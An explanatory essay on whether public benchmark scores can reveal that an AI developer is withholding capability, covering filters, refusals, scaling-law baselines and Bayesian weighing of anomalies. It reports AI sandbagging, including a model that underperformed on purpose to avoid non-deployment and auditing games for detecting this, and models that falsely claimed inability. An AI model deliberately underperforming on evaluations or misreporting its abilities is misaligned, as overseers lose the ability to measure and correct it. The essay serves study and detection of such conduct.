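# Can outsiders tell from public benchmark results that an AI developer is withholding capability?

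## What withholding means and what outsiders can see

Capability withholding is a developer's deliberate choice to give the public less capability than it has or could readily release. Here, "developer" means a company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some developers withhold capability openly, often citing safety, and outsiders suspect that others do it quietly. Few of these outsiders can see inside the company, so they reason from the many test results that developers and independent testers publish.

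Suspicion that a developer is withholding capability usually starts with an odd result. Suppose an imaginary developer, Tarn, releases a model called Tarn 3, which ranks second in mathematics and third in programming on a public leaderboard, a table that ranks models by their test results. In chemistry it ranks fortieth, behind models two years older. Within a day, people online are arguing that such a gap can't be an accident and that Tarn must have put a cap on the model, meaning a deliberate limit on what a released model can do or will deliver, in one domain or in all. They may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Tarn may have trained the model on very little chemistry because its customers are software firms. The leaderboard's grading program may have misread the way Tarn 3 writes formulas. Or the chemistry test may have had only sixty questions, and Tarn 3 may have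 scored badly by chance. Each explanation would produce the same scores, and the question is whether outsiders can tell from those scores which one is correct.

### Scores and the conditions behind them

The glossary for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised and often quantitative test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it got right. The glossary describes capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Changing those conditions can change a score substantially, even when the model and its developer's intentions stay the same.

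One large change of this kind is turning on reasoning mode, in which a model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests models, ran Anthropic's then-new Claude Sonnet 4 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The model scored 76.3% with reasoning and 38.5% without. Comparing one company's reasoning score with another's non-reasoning score could therefore show a gap this wide without revealing anything about what either company was withholding.

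These conditions are part of what is called elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, token budget and settings a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Tokens are the words and word-pieces a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how much it may write before it must answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside testers guidance on elicitation. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network's members warn of errors in both directions. Weak elicitation misses abilities that a model doesn't display under default settings, while a tester who keeps adjusting prompts against the questions used for the final score will overfit to them and overstate the model's ability. More reasoning effort generally raises scores but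 costs more. Two companies that serve the same model can deliver materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

The guidance also separates fairness in grading from fairness in prompts and settings. Grading should be identical for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. A leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt can therefore underrate Tarn 3.

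Some models refuse certain questions, and testers have to choose how to count those refusals. Some developers also use a fallback, which passes a request to a weaker model when a safety filter flags it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, one tester scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 93.18% with the fallback switched on and 55.56% with every refusal marked as a failure. The higher score put the model in second place and the lower one in ninety-fourth.

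### The forms withholding can take

A developer can hold capability back at almost any point between planning a model and answering a particular request. Tarn, being imaginary, can do all of it:

- Keeping a whole model private. Tarn finishes a model much stronger than Tarn 3, uses it in-house and never puts it on sale.
- Releasing a smaller or less trained model. Tarn sells a model a fifth the size of its best one, or a copy that it saved halfway through training.
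- Removing training data. Tarn strips virology papers out of the text before training begins, so the model never learns what was in them.
- Reducing a skill in training. Tarn finds that its model writes working attacks on software, and trains it further until it mostly fails to.
- Blocking or rerouting requests. A filter catches a question about nerve agents, and the user gets a refusal or an older model's answer.
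- Silently weakening answers. A user asks for help with an experiment in machine learning and gets deliberately mediocre advice, with no sign that the model could have done better.
- Underperforming only on tests. Tarn trains its model to fail the hacking test that a regulator runs, and then sells customers a model that hacks well.

A filter leaves the model's virology skill intact, and Tarn could restore public access to it in an afternoon by switching the filter off. A model that never saw the virology papers has no such skill to restore, and retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Whether Tarn "could readily release" a virology-capable model is therefore a matter of degree, and depends partly on whether it kept a version trained on the full data. The definition is also loose enough that, on a broad reading, every developer that spends a few weeks testing a finished model before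 launch would count as withholding.

Underperforming only on tests fits the definition least well, because Tarn's customers get the full product and the public lacks only an accurate account of it. It is on the list because outsiders start from the test scores, and a low score looks the same whether Tarn made the model underperform only on the test or weakened it for everybody.

### Sandbagging

Rigging a test in this way is called sandbagging, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined in 2024 as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". "Strategic" means that whoever causes the low result expects to benefit from it, which excludes accidents. "Underperformance" means that the model shows significantly less than its actual capability, which they take to be the best performance that the best current elicitation methods can get from it. "Evaluation" excludes everyday use. They call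 it developer sandbagging when the company arranges the low score, and AI system sandbagging when the model does so itself, for instance because a high score on a dangerous skill would lead its developer to modify it.

The term "sandbagging" is used in different ways, which can mislead readers. Bengio and colleagues define it only as behaviour of a model or system, so a researcher who reports that a model "sandbagged" may not be accusing the company of anything.

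Sandbagging and withholding overlap only in part. A company that keeps its best model in-house is withholding capability but not sandbagging. If a company rigs a regulator's test and then sells the model at full strength, it has sandbagged without withholding anything from its customers. When a model fails a test on purpose against its developer's wishes, the developer isn't withholding anything, and the case matters here only because it is another possible explanation for a low score.

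Both concepts depend on intent, which leaves no mark of its own in a model. Suppose the text Tarn trained on contained thousands of wrong answers to chemistry questions. The model will do badly at chemistry whether an employee planted them or a program collected them with other web pages. Van der Weij and colleagues concede that it may be hard to show conclusively what a developer believed at the time, and they had in mind evaluators who can test the model themselves, which gives them more evidence than someone reading a leaderboard has.

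### Withholding without deceit

Much withholding is public, and some of it is uncontroversial. A developer can announce a restriction, explain it, and tell users each time it applies. Disclosure can also be partial. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic promised to notify users whenever a filter sent their request to a weaker model. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's documentation also described weakened answers on AI research that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed this policy but hidden each instance of it, a practice it soon changed.

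Safety is the motive that developers most often give for withholding capability, and it explains limits on biology, chemistry and hacking. Cost can have a similar effect even without safety concerns, because long reasoning is expensive to run and a company may decide not to sell as much of it as its model could use. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised the published score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was looking into restoring the old score because the higher one reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Whatever OpenAI's reason for not selling that level, the gap between the two scores is a small example of capability that a developer has and the public does not.

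Developers may also withhold capability for competitive reasons. A rival can train its own model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, so a developer has something to gain by limiting what strangers can extract. Anthropic named distillation among the triggers for its fallback. A developer may also have good reasons for not disclosing a restriction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for much deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies but accept that many details bearing on safety and security are "legitimately confidential". Silence about a cap is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and it is no evidence of whether the cap exists.

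### What outsiders have, and what they lack

Published scores are the most plentiful evidence. Developers release a table of them with each new model, and independent organisations maintain their own. The table from Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists each model's exact version, how the public can access it, and an aggregate score with a margin of error. It also has a column for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Independent reruns are a check on the developers' figures. In a study of GPQA results, Epoch AI compared companies' reported scores for their own models with its own measurements, and tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain.

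Anyone with a paid account can do something similar on a smaller scale through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and collect the answers. Outsiders can do more with open-weight models. The developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

Researchers describe these degrees of access with terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapted from software testing. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities the model uses to pick its next word. White-box access lets the outsider see everything inside the model and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, documentation, source code and internal test results.

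That last kind matters at least as much as the others when outsiders suspect withholding. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access to it, but researchers can study it for years without learning whether its developer has a better model that it hasn't released.

Ordinary leaderboard readers are near the bottom of this scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who get no access before a model's release and can test only the commercial version. The safeguards on that version can hide the model's true ceiling, and limits on the number of requests may keep samples too small for statistically significant results. Evaluators invited by a company sometimes get a version without refusals, and comparing it with the public version would show directly how much the safeguards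 reduce performance. But their access is often also black-box and brief. For example, two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nearly all outsiders lack the information they would need to judge how good a model ought to be. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Companies published plenty of evaluation results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public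 information whether a company has softened or left out an unfavourable finding.

Internal versions are the other large gap in what outsiders can see. When Claude Fable 5 came out, independent testers could not compare it with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted model it was derived from, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Outsiders at least knew that a stronger version existed and what it was called, whereas with Tarn they would have to guess.

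### Which evidence counts as a public benchmark pattern

A public benchmark pattern is a regularity, or a break in one, among scores that anyone can look up or produce with an ordinary paid account, considered together with any settings the tester reports. Examples include Tarn 3's slump in chemistry, a fall in a score from one version of a model to the next, a mismatch between a developer's figure and an independent rerun, and a non-reasoning mode that does nearly as well as other companies' reasoning modes. Refusal and fallback rates also count when testers publish them with the scores.

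Open weights count here only as a way to run the benchmarks. Outsiders can also retrain a model to see whether a missing skill returns quickly, examine its internals, or draw on leaked documents, staff testimony and the developer's own admissions. All of this evidence can be public, and some of it is far stronger than any benchmark score, but conclusions based on it are not inferences from benchmark results.

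With the boundary drawn this way, outsiders can see almost no sign of one form of withholding. If Tarn never releases a model, that model has no public scores, and the scores of the models Tarn does sell may look ordinary.

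## Stating the suspicion so that evidence can count for or against it

"Tarn is holding back" fits any score that Tarn 3 could get. Someone who suspects Tarn can read a low chemistry score as evidence of a cap and a high one as evidence that Tarn has something even better in-house. Because the claim fits every result, no result can support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general rule that two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible outcome is more probable under one than under the other. Anyone who suspects Tarn therefore has to name a result that would be likely if Tarn had capped the model and unlikely under innocent explanations, preferably before looking at more scores.

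### From a suspicion to a claim

The claim has to specify the version of the model. "Tarn 3" may mean the version behind the API, the one in Tarn's own app, or a version that Tarn updated in March, and Tarn could have capped only one of them. The claim should also name a skill narrower than "science", because a filter for nerve agents would not affect most answers on a chemistry exam.

The form of the cap matters because each form affects benchmark results differently. A filter produces refusals, or answers at the level of an older model, on the topics it flags. Training the model to be worse at a skill produces wrong answers. If Tarn rigged the model to do badly on one particular test, it should perform normally on a new test with similar questions.

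The claim also needs fixed settings for the comparison and a baseline, which is the score the model would be expected to get if the developer had withheld nothing. The full claim might read: "Tarn trained the API version of Tarn 3 to be worse at organic chemistry. In reasoning mode it will score at least fifteen points below its baseline on three organic chemistry tests with separate graders, by answering wrongly rather than by refusing." The claim is false if Tarn 3 reaches the baseline on two of the three tests, or if most of the missing points come from answers the grader couldn't read. Whoever made the claim may still believe that Tarn is holding back somewhere else, but that is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

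Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch and re-released it with an extra filter for cybersecurity requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model then scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June, while its results on other professional work hardly changed. These results fit the claim that the filter reduced the model's coding performance and affected little else. A steady coding score, or a similar drop on other work, would have counted against that claim.

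### What else could produce the gap

Seven other explanations come up often enough to check each time. Two of them are post-training, the later phase of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and serving, which means running the finished model for customers.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Does a cap predict the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Weakness in every task that needs one basic ability, such as seeing fine detail in images, from launch onwards | Seldom, if the cap covers one subject. Selling a smaller model to save money would look the same |
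| Data mix | Low scores in one subject, with general ability intact | Yes, on ordinary tests |
| Commercial priorities | High scores in what customers pay for and slow progress elsewhere, often over several versions | Often, though a safety cap should follow danger rather than the market |
| Weak post-training | Misread instructions, wrong answer formats, and large gains from a better prompt or a few examples | Partly, because better elicitation can also undo shallow suppression |
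| Refusals counted as failures | Lost points cluster on sensitive topics, whatever the difficulty, and come back when the tester leaves refusals out | Yes, if the cap is a filter. A skill that the developer trained down gives wrong answers instead |
| Serving faults | A sudden fall with no new version, often in unrelated skills or at one hosting company only, that ends after a repair | At first. A cap should last longer and affect chosen topics |
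| Sandbagging by the model | Lower scores when the prompt reveals a test or a penalty for doing well, and normal work otherwise | Yes, if the developer rigged the model for the test |

The rows overlap in practice. Commercial priorities mostly affect a model through the data a company buys and the post-training it pays for, and they can leave a lasting profile of strengths and weaknesses, such as what Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" in Anthropic's models. Serving faults are easy to mistake for caps, as users have done before.

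Some low scores have mundane causes. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a launch announcement, describes a model that accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could. An earlier Claude might have failed a question about a crowded screenshot because the image's resolution was too low for it to read the small print. The announcement also warns that prompts written for older models can give unexpected results, because the new model takes instructions more literally. If a leaderboard reuses its old prompts, the new model's scores could therefore look like a loss of ability.

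Refusals are the best documented of the seven. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave four models 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Fable 5 came last with 79.7%, but it refused 222 questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. The other three models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the full set. The refused questions weren't especially hard, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 that Fable 5 either refused or got wrong. Basic science accounted for 92.3% of the refusals, against 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered.

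Leaving refusals out also has risks, because the remaining questions may be easier. On a test of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases, which left six answers to score. With a plainer prompt, it answered another 104, and its first guess was right in 39.4% of them, well above the other models' results on the whole test. But Okonkwo and colleagues point out that those 104 cases got past the filter and may not be typical. The researchers also never saw the fallback that Anthropic had advertised. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged question sent through the API gets a refusal unless the tester switches the fallback on.

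None of this is evidence against a cap. Because Anthropic deliberately filters biology questions, and says so, 79.7% does not measure what the model knows about medicine.

Published scores don't always let readers catch that error. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals, unreadable answers and failed responses as incorrect, because a licensing exam measures correct answers. That rule is sensible for an exam, but the resulting score combines cases that the table lists in separate rows.

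### When a refusal looks like inability

A filter's refusals are easy to spot because the API labels them. But a model can also refuse in words that read like an admission that it lacks the ability. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a post on the company's alignment research blog, describes a small demonstration with Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers asked the model whether, morality aside, it was "physically" able to draw various things in ASCII art, which is made of typed characters. For a cat, the model answered yes and drew one. For a bomb, it answered that it had no ability to draw in ASCII or any other medium. It also said it could draw a mango and a person skiing, but not death or tear gas.

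The researchers tried pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the answer switched from "can" to "can't", and in none did it switch from "can't" to "can".

Similar behaviour appeared elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access, readily listed GitHub code repositories about "delicious fish" but said it couldn't search GitHub when asked about "rotten fish". An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer had been browsing Wikipedia for hours. When a researcher then asked a fresh copy to find photos of the researcher online, that copy said it had no internet access. The researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, and it clicked on the icon next to Firefox.

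These are anecdotes, and Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often this happens or why. The researchers hand-picked the examples and suspected that the word "physically" had made the model less confident. But the examples show how a tester could go wrong. Someone who tested drawing only with requests involving bombs and tear gas would conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet had never learned to draw, and a program that scans for common refusal phrases might not flag its answers as refusals.

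The remedy is to test the same skill on different subjects. If Tarn 3 can balance equations for fertilisers but responds that it can't balance equally simple ones for explosives, it doesn't lack the skill. Even then, Tarn may not have intended to limit the model's performance on equations. The false response may be a side effect of training the model to decline dangerous requests politely.

Sandbagging by the model is harder to exclude. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Outsiders can try the same comparison on any model they can prompt.

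If the comparison shows nothing, outsiders have learned little. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of testers far more access than any leaderboard reader has, and the testers still couldn't reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from normal ones. At first they accused all three of the normal models. The game was harder than most real cases would be, because the people who built the normal models had tried to make them look suspicious, but the testers could also examine the models' internals.

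### Skills never learned and skills suppressed

Suppose two developers publish the same low score in virology. One never trained its model on virology, and the other did but then trained the model not to use that knowledge. Researchers have built small models of both kinds and compared them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the main training text. They trained others on everything and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Both kinds did about equally badly on questions related to biological threats and kept almost all of their general ability, so a leaderboard would have shown the same weakness in each.

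The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even when the new text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a difference that can be detected without retraining the models. When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well, while the circuit-broken models kept failing. Anyone with a paid account can run a test like this. It gives only a clue, because circuit breaking is one of many ways to suppress a capability, and a model suppressed in another way might still be able to find the answer in the passage.

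Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the two cases even more alike. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until they matched almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 more steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

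If Tarn 3 relearned chemistry unusually fast, that would be good evidence that it was once more capable in chemistry. Slow relearning would not rule out suppression. When Lee and colleagues trained an untrained model to imitate a suppressed one, the copy relearned the missing skill slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. Developers routinely make such copies because a smaller copy is cheaper to run. Tarn could suppress a skill, train a new model to imitate the suppressed one, and sell a product that appears never to have had the skill.

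How quickly a model relearns a skill does not show why the skill was missing, because an accidental gap in the training data would leave much the same model as a deliberate one.

### Whether declining to invest is withholding

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2. Users had found its prose "unwieldy" compared with the older GPT-4.5's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* quotes him as adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

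Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities. In a table of scores, the result could look similar to withheld capability.

Both companies made a deliberate choice, and either choice could leave the public with a model that was weaker in one respect than it might have been. But if both count as withholding, every developer is withholding whatever it hasn't spent money on, and no evidence could clear it of the charge. Our definition requires a capability that the developer has or could readily release. A neglected capability usually doesn't meet that condition. OpenAI wasn't known to have a version of GPT-5.2 that wrote better ready to release, and making one would have taken effort that it was spending elsewhere.

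However, a rich company can often find the staff for a project it cares about, so what Altman calls "limited bandwidth" is partly a choice. A developer could also withhold data from a model so that it never acquires a skill, and then describe the result as a matter of priorities.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the developer would have accepted the skill if it came without extra work or expense. OpenAI presumably would have, since Altman promised better writing in later versions. Anthropic presumably would not have, for this model, since it was trying to reduce the skill. This test counts deleting virology papers to keep a model ignorant as withholding, but not neglecting to buy them. Some cases stay mixed. For example, Tarn might choose a data set because it is cheap and also be relieved that it contains no virology.

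Whether a developer is withholding capability depends on what it intended, which no benchmark measures. Outsiders can tell OpenAI's neglect from Anthropic's suppression because both companies described what they had done. Without a statement, document or witness, scores can at most support the claim that a model doesn't display a skill that comparable models have.

### Weighing an anomaly

Even a well-specified anomaly has to be weighed against how rare caps are. Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98. The rule is:

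**odds of a cap after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a cap than if there isn't. For a medical test, it equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of models have a hidden cap on chemistry, and that a slump like Tarn 3's appears in 50% of capped models and 10% of uncapped ones. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a slump raises the odds of a cap from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would have caps, and 10 of those would slump. Of the 980 without caps, 98 would slump. Someone who accused the developers of all 108 slumping models would be right about 10 of the models.

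Now suppose only 1% of uncapped models slump. The likelihood ratio becomes 50, and the probability of a cap rises to about 50%. Having more of the capped models slump would help far less. If every capped model slumped, but so did 10% of the uncapped ones, the probability would reach only 17%.

In the invented example, the probability that Tarn used a cap was 9%. It would be a mistake to conclude that it was 90% because only 10% of uncapped models slump. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, discuss the courtroom version of this mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a prosecutor argues that the defendant is guilty because the evidence would be very improbable if the defendant were innocent.

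The 10% combines all the innocent explanations. Suppose that 100 of the 980 uncapped models had little chemistry in their training data, and 60 of them slump. Another 80 had grading or serving faults, and 30 of them slump. Of the remaining 800, eight slump for reasons nobody has identified. If a tester checks Tarn 3 and finds no such faults, those 30 cases drop out, and the probability of a cap rises from 9% to about 13%. Ruling out thin training data as well would raise it to about 56%, but thin data is among the hardest explanations to rule out from ordinary scores.

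In real cases nobody knows how many slumps belong in the unexplained group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can almost never calculate the probability of the evidence given that none of the listed explanations is true. If an analyst leaves out the possibility that none of them is true, the remaining explanation looks more probable than it should.

Further tests help only if they are independent. Three independent chemistry tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 125 and raise a 2% prior to about 72%. If all three use a grader that misreads Tarn 3's formulas, they count as one test, and the probability is still 9%.

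### What a motive adds

The 2% in the example is the prior, the probability of a cap before anyone looks at the scores, and it should reflect the developer's motive. A developer has an obvious safety reason to limit nerve agent chemistry and no obvious reason to limit poetry, so the prior should be higher for a cap on chemistry. If Tarn's situation justified a prior of 10% instead of 2%, the same slump, with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the probability to about 36%.

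The increase should reflect how often developers with that motive actually impose hidden caps, which is probably much less often than they have the motive. Almost every AI company would like to spend less on computing, and most have rivals that might copy their models. But high scores sell models, which gives companies a strong reason to avoid hidden caps. Some motives also support the innocent explanations just as well. A wish to save money could as easily lead Tarn never to develop a skill as to cap one it has. A company that limits a skill for safety reasons can usually say so, and may gain credit for it.

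A motive therefore can't replace a result that helps distinguish a capped model from an uncapped one. If the scores are equally likely with and without a cap, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however strong Tarn's motive for a cap might be. Anyone who has already used the motive to raise the prior shouldn't count it again as evidence.

A developer's record is a better guide to whether it is withholding capability than its motives alone. Claude Fable 5 originally had a silent safeguard on AI research, which Anthropic later replaced with a fallback to an Opus model. This justifies a higher prior that Anthropic is withholding capability in that field, but even a real cap may explain very few of the odd results that people blame on it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, reports that the original safeguard triggered on 0.03% of queries, and criticizes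 it because it would make people suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked strange. If the model also gave strange answers to 1% of queries for ordinary reasons, then out of 10,000 queries the safeguard would account for three strange answers and ordinary error for about a hundred. The safeguard's share would be higher among questions about AI research, but a user who blamed it for every strange answer would still usually be wrong unless it triggered on more than about 1% of those questions.

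## Working out what a model should have scored

A claim that Tarn 3 scores fifteen points below its baseline in organic chemistry is only as reliable as the baseline. Outsiders have to estimate that baseline from what they can see, because Tarn hasn't released an uncapped Tarn 3 and may never have built one. Subtracting the estimate from the actual score gives the residual, which is negative when the model scores below the estimate.

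Some methods predict a model's score from the compute used to train it, and others from its results on other tests. Researchers developed both kinds of method to measure and forecast progress, not to detect companies withholding capability. The equations show why even a very accurate baseline can miss a cap completely.

### Predicting a score from training compute

Models generally improve as developers spend more compute on training them, and the improvement is regular enough to fit with a curve, known as a scaling law. In the standard form, the logarithm of a model's error falls along a straight line as the logarithm of its training compute rises. A percentage score can't follow a straight line forever, since it has to stop at 0 and 100, so researchers who predict benchmark scores often use an S-shaped logistic curve instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling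 Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write it like this:

**logit(E) ≈ β × log(compute) + α**

E is the share of the test that a model gets wrong, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(E / (1 − E)). β and α are constant within a family of models, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2. β is negative because errors fall as compute grows. With the signs reversed, the same equation gives the share a model gets right.

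Suppose, using invented figures, that a Tarn model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 50% on a chemistry test, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to the logit of the score. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations should then score 73%, and one trained with 10²⁶ should score 88%.

To place Tarn 3 on this curve, an outsider needs its training compute. Ruan and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers, but developers of closed models, which customers can use only through an app or an API, seldom do. Epoch AI's staff remarked in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models,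 especially recent ones.

If the best estimate is that Tarn used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the baseline could be anywhere from 73% to 88%. A score of 75% would be 2 points above the baseline at the low end of that range and 13 points below it at the high end.

Even a published compute figure wouldn't be enough to work out what Tarn 3 should have scored. Researchers typically fit the two constants on three to five models from one family, and the fit holds only while the developer trains its models the same way. If Tarn changed its training text between Tarn 2 and Tarn 3, the old curve is a poor guide to the new model. The six-times formula also covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training and the extra calculation that a reasoning mode does while answering. A capped Tarn 3 in reasoning mode might therefore beat a baseline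 fitted on older models that lack such a mode.

### Predicting a score from other scores

Ruan and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need the compute figure. Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so they supposed that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences. They call the result an observational scaling law, because it relies on models that already exist instead of new training runs. It has three parts:

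- **B ≈ γ · S.** B is a model's result on a standard test. S is a short list of latent capabilities, numbers inferred from many benchmark scores. The dot means multiplying each number in S by a weight and adding up the products. Each test has its own weights, γ, which are the same for every model.
- **S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν.** θ and ν belong to a family of models, and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability.
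- **logit(E) ≈ β · S + α.** E is the error on the test of interest, which may be much harder than the standard ones.

An outsider can infer S from the standard results and put it into the last equation to get a baseline, without using the middle equation. This makes it possible to place GPT-4 on the same curve as open models, even though OpenAI has not published its training compute.

Ruan and colleagues checked the idea on 77 models from 21 families, using tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming,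 and the third to programming. Within each family that used a consistent training recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

They also fitted a curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it closely predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. If OpenAI had secretly weakened GPT-4 as an agent but left its other skills alone, the prediction would have been too high. Outsiders who suspect a developer of withholding capability need this sort of baseline, built from other companies' models and from tests that the alleged withholding would not affect.

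The 97% describes variation only on the tests that Ruan and colleagues chose. None of those tests measured chemistry on its own, so a model could fit the pattern perfectly and still have an unusual chemistry score. The 77 models were also base models, which had not gone through post-training, although the results were similar for a set of instruction-following models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

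### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Observational scaling laws work best when nearly every model has taken nearly every test. Public results are patchier than that, because testers retire old benchmarks as models master them and rarely go back to run new ones on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the gaps by borrowing from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Their equation is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI:

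**score = σ(α(C − D))**

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the inverse of the logit, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. C doesn't stand for compute, and the equation doesn't include compute, the release date or the developer's name.

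Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer results. A full table would have had 6,802 entries, so about four out of five were missing. A program adjusted every C, D and α together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the actual ones. Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change any prediction, so the researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

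The fit is good for such a simple equation. R², the share of variation in the scores that the predictions account for, averages 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But the equation was fitted to the same scores it predicts, so these figures overstate how well it would predict new ones. Even with an average of 0.71, predictions for individual models could still be far off.

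Some of the gaps between predicted and actual scores vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its prediction. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The GeoBench results would also be consistent with a deliberate cap on the Claude models' vision.

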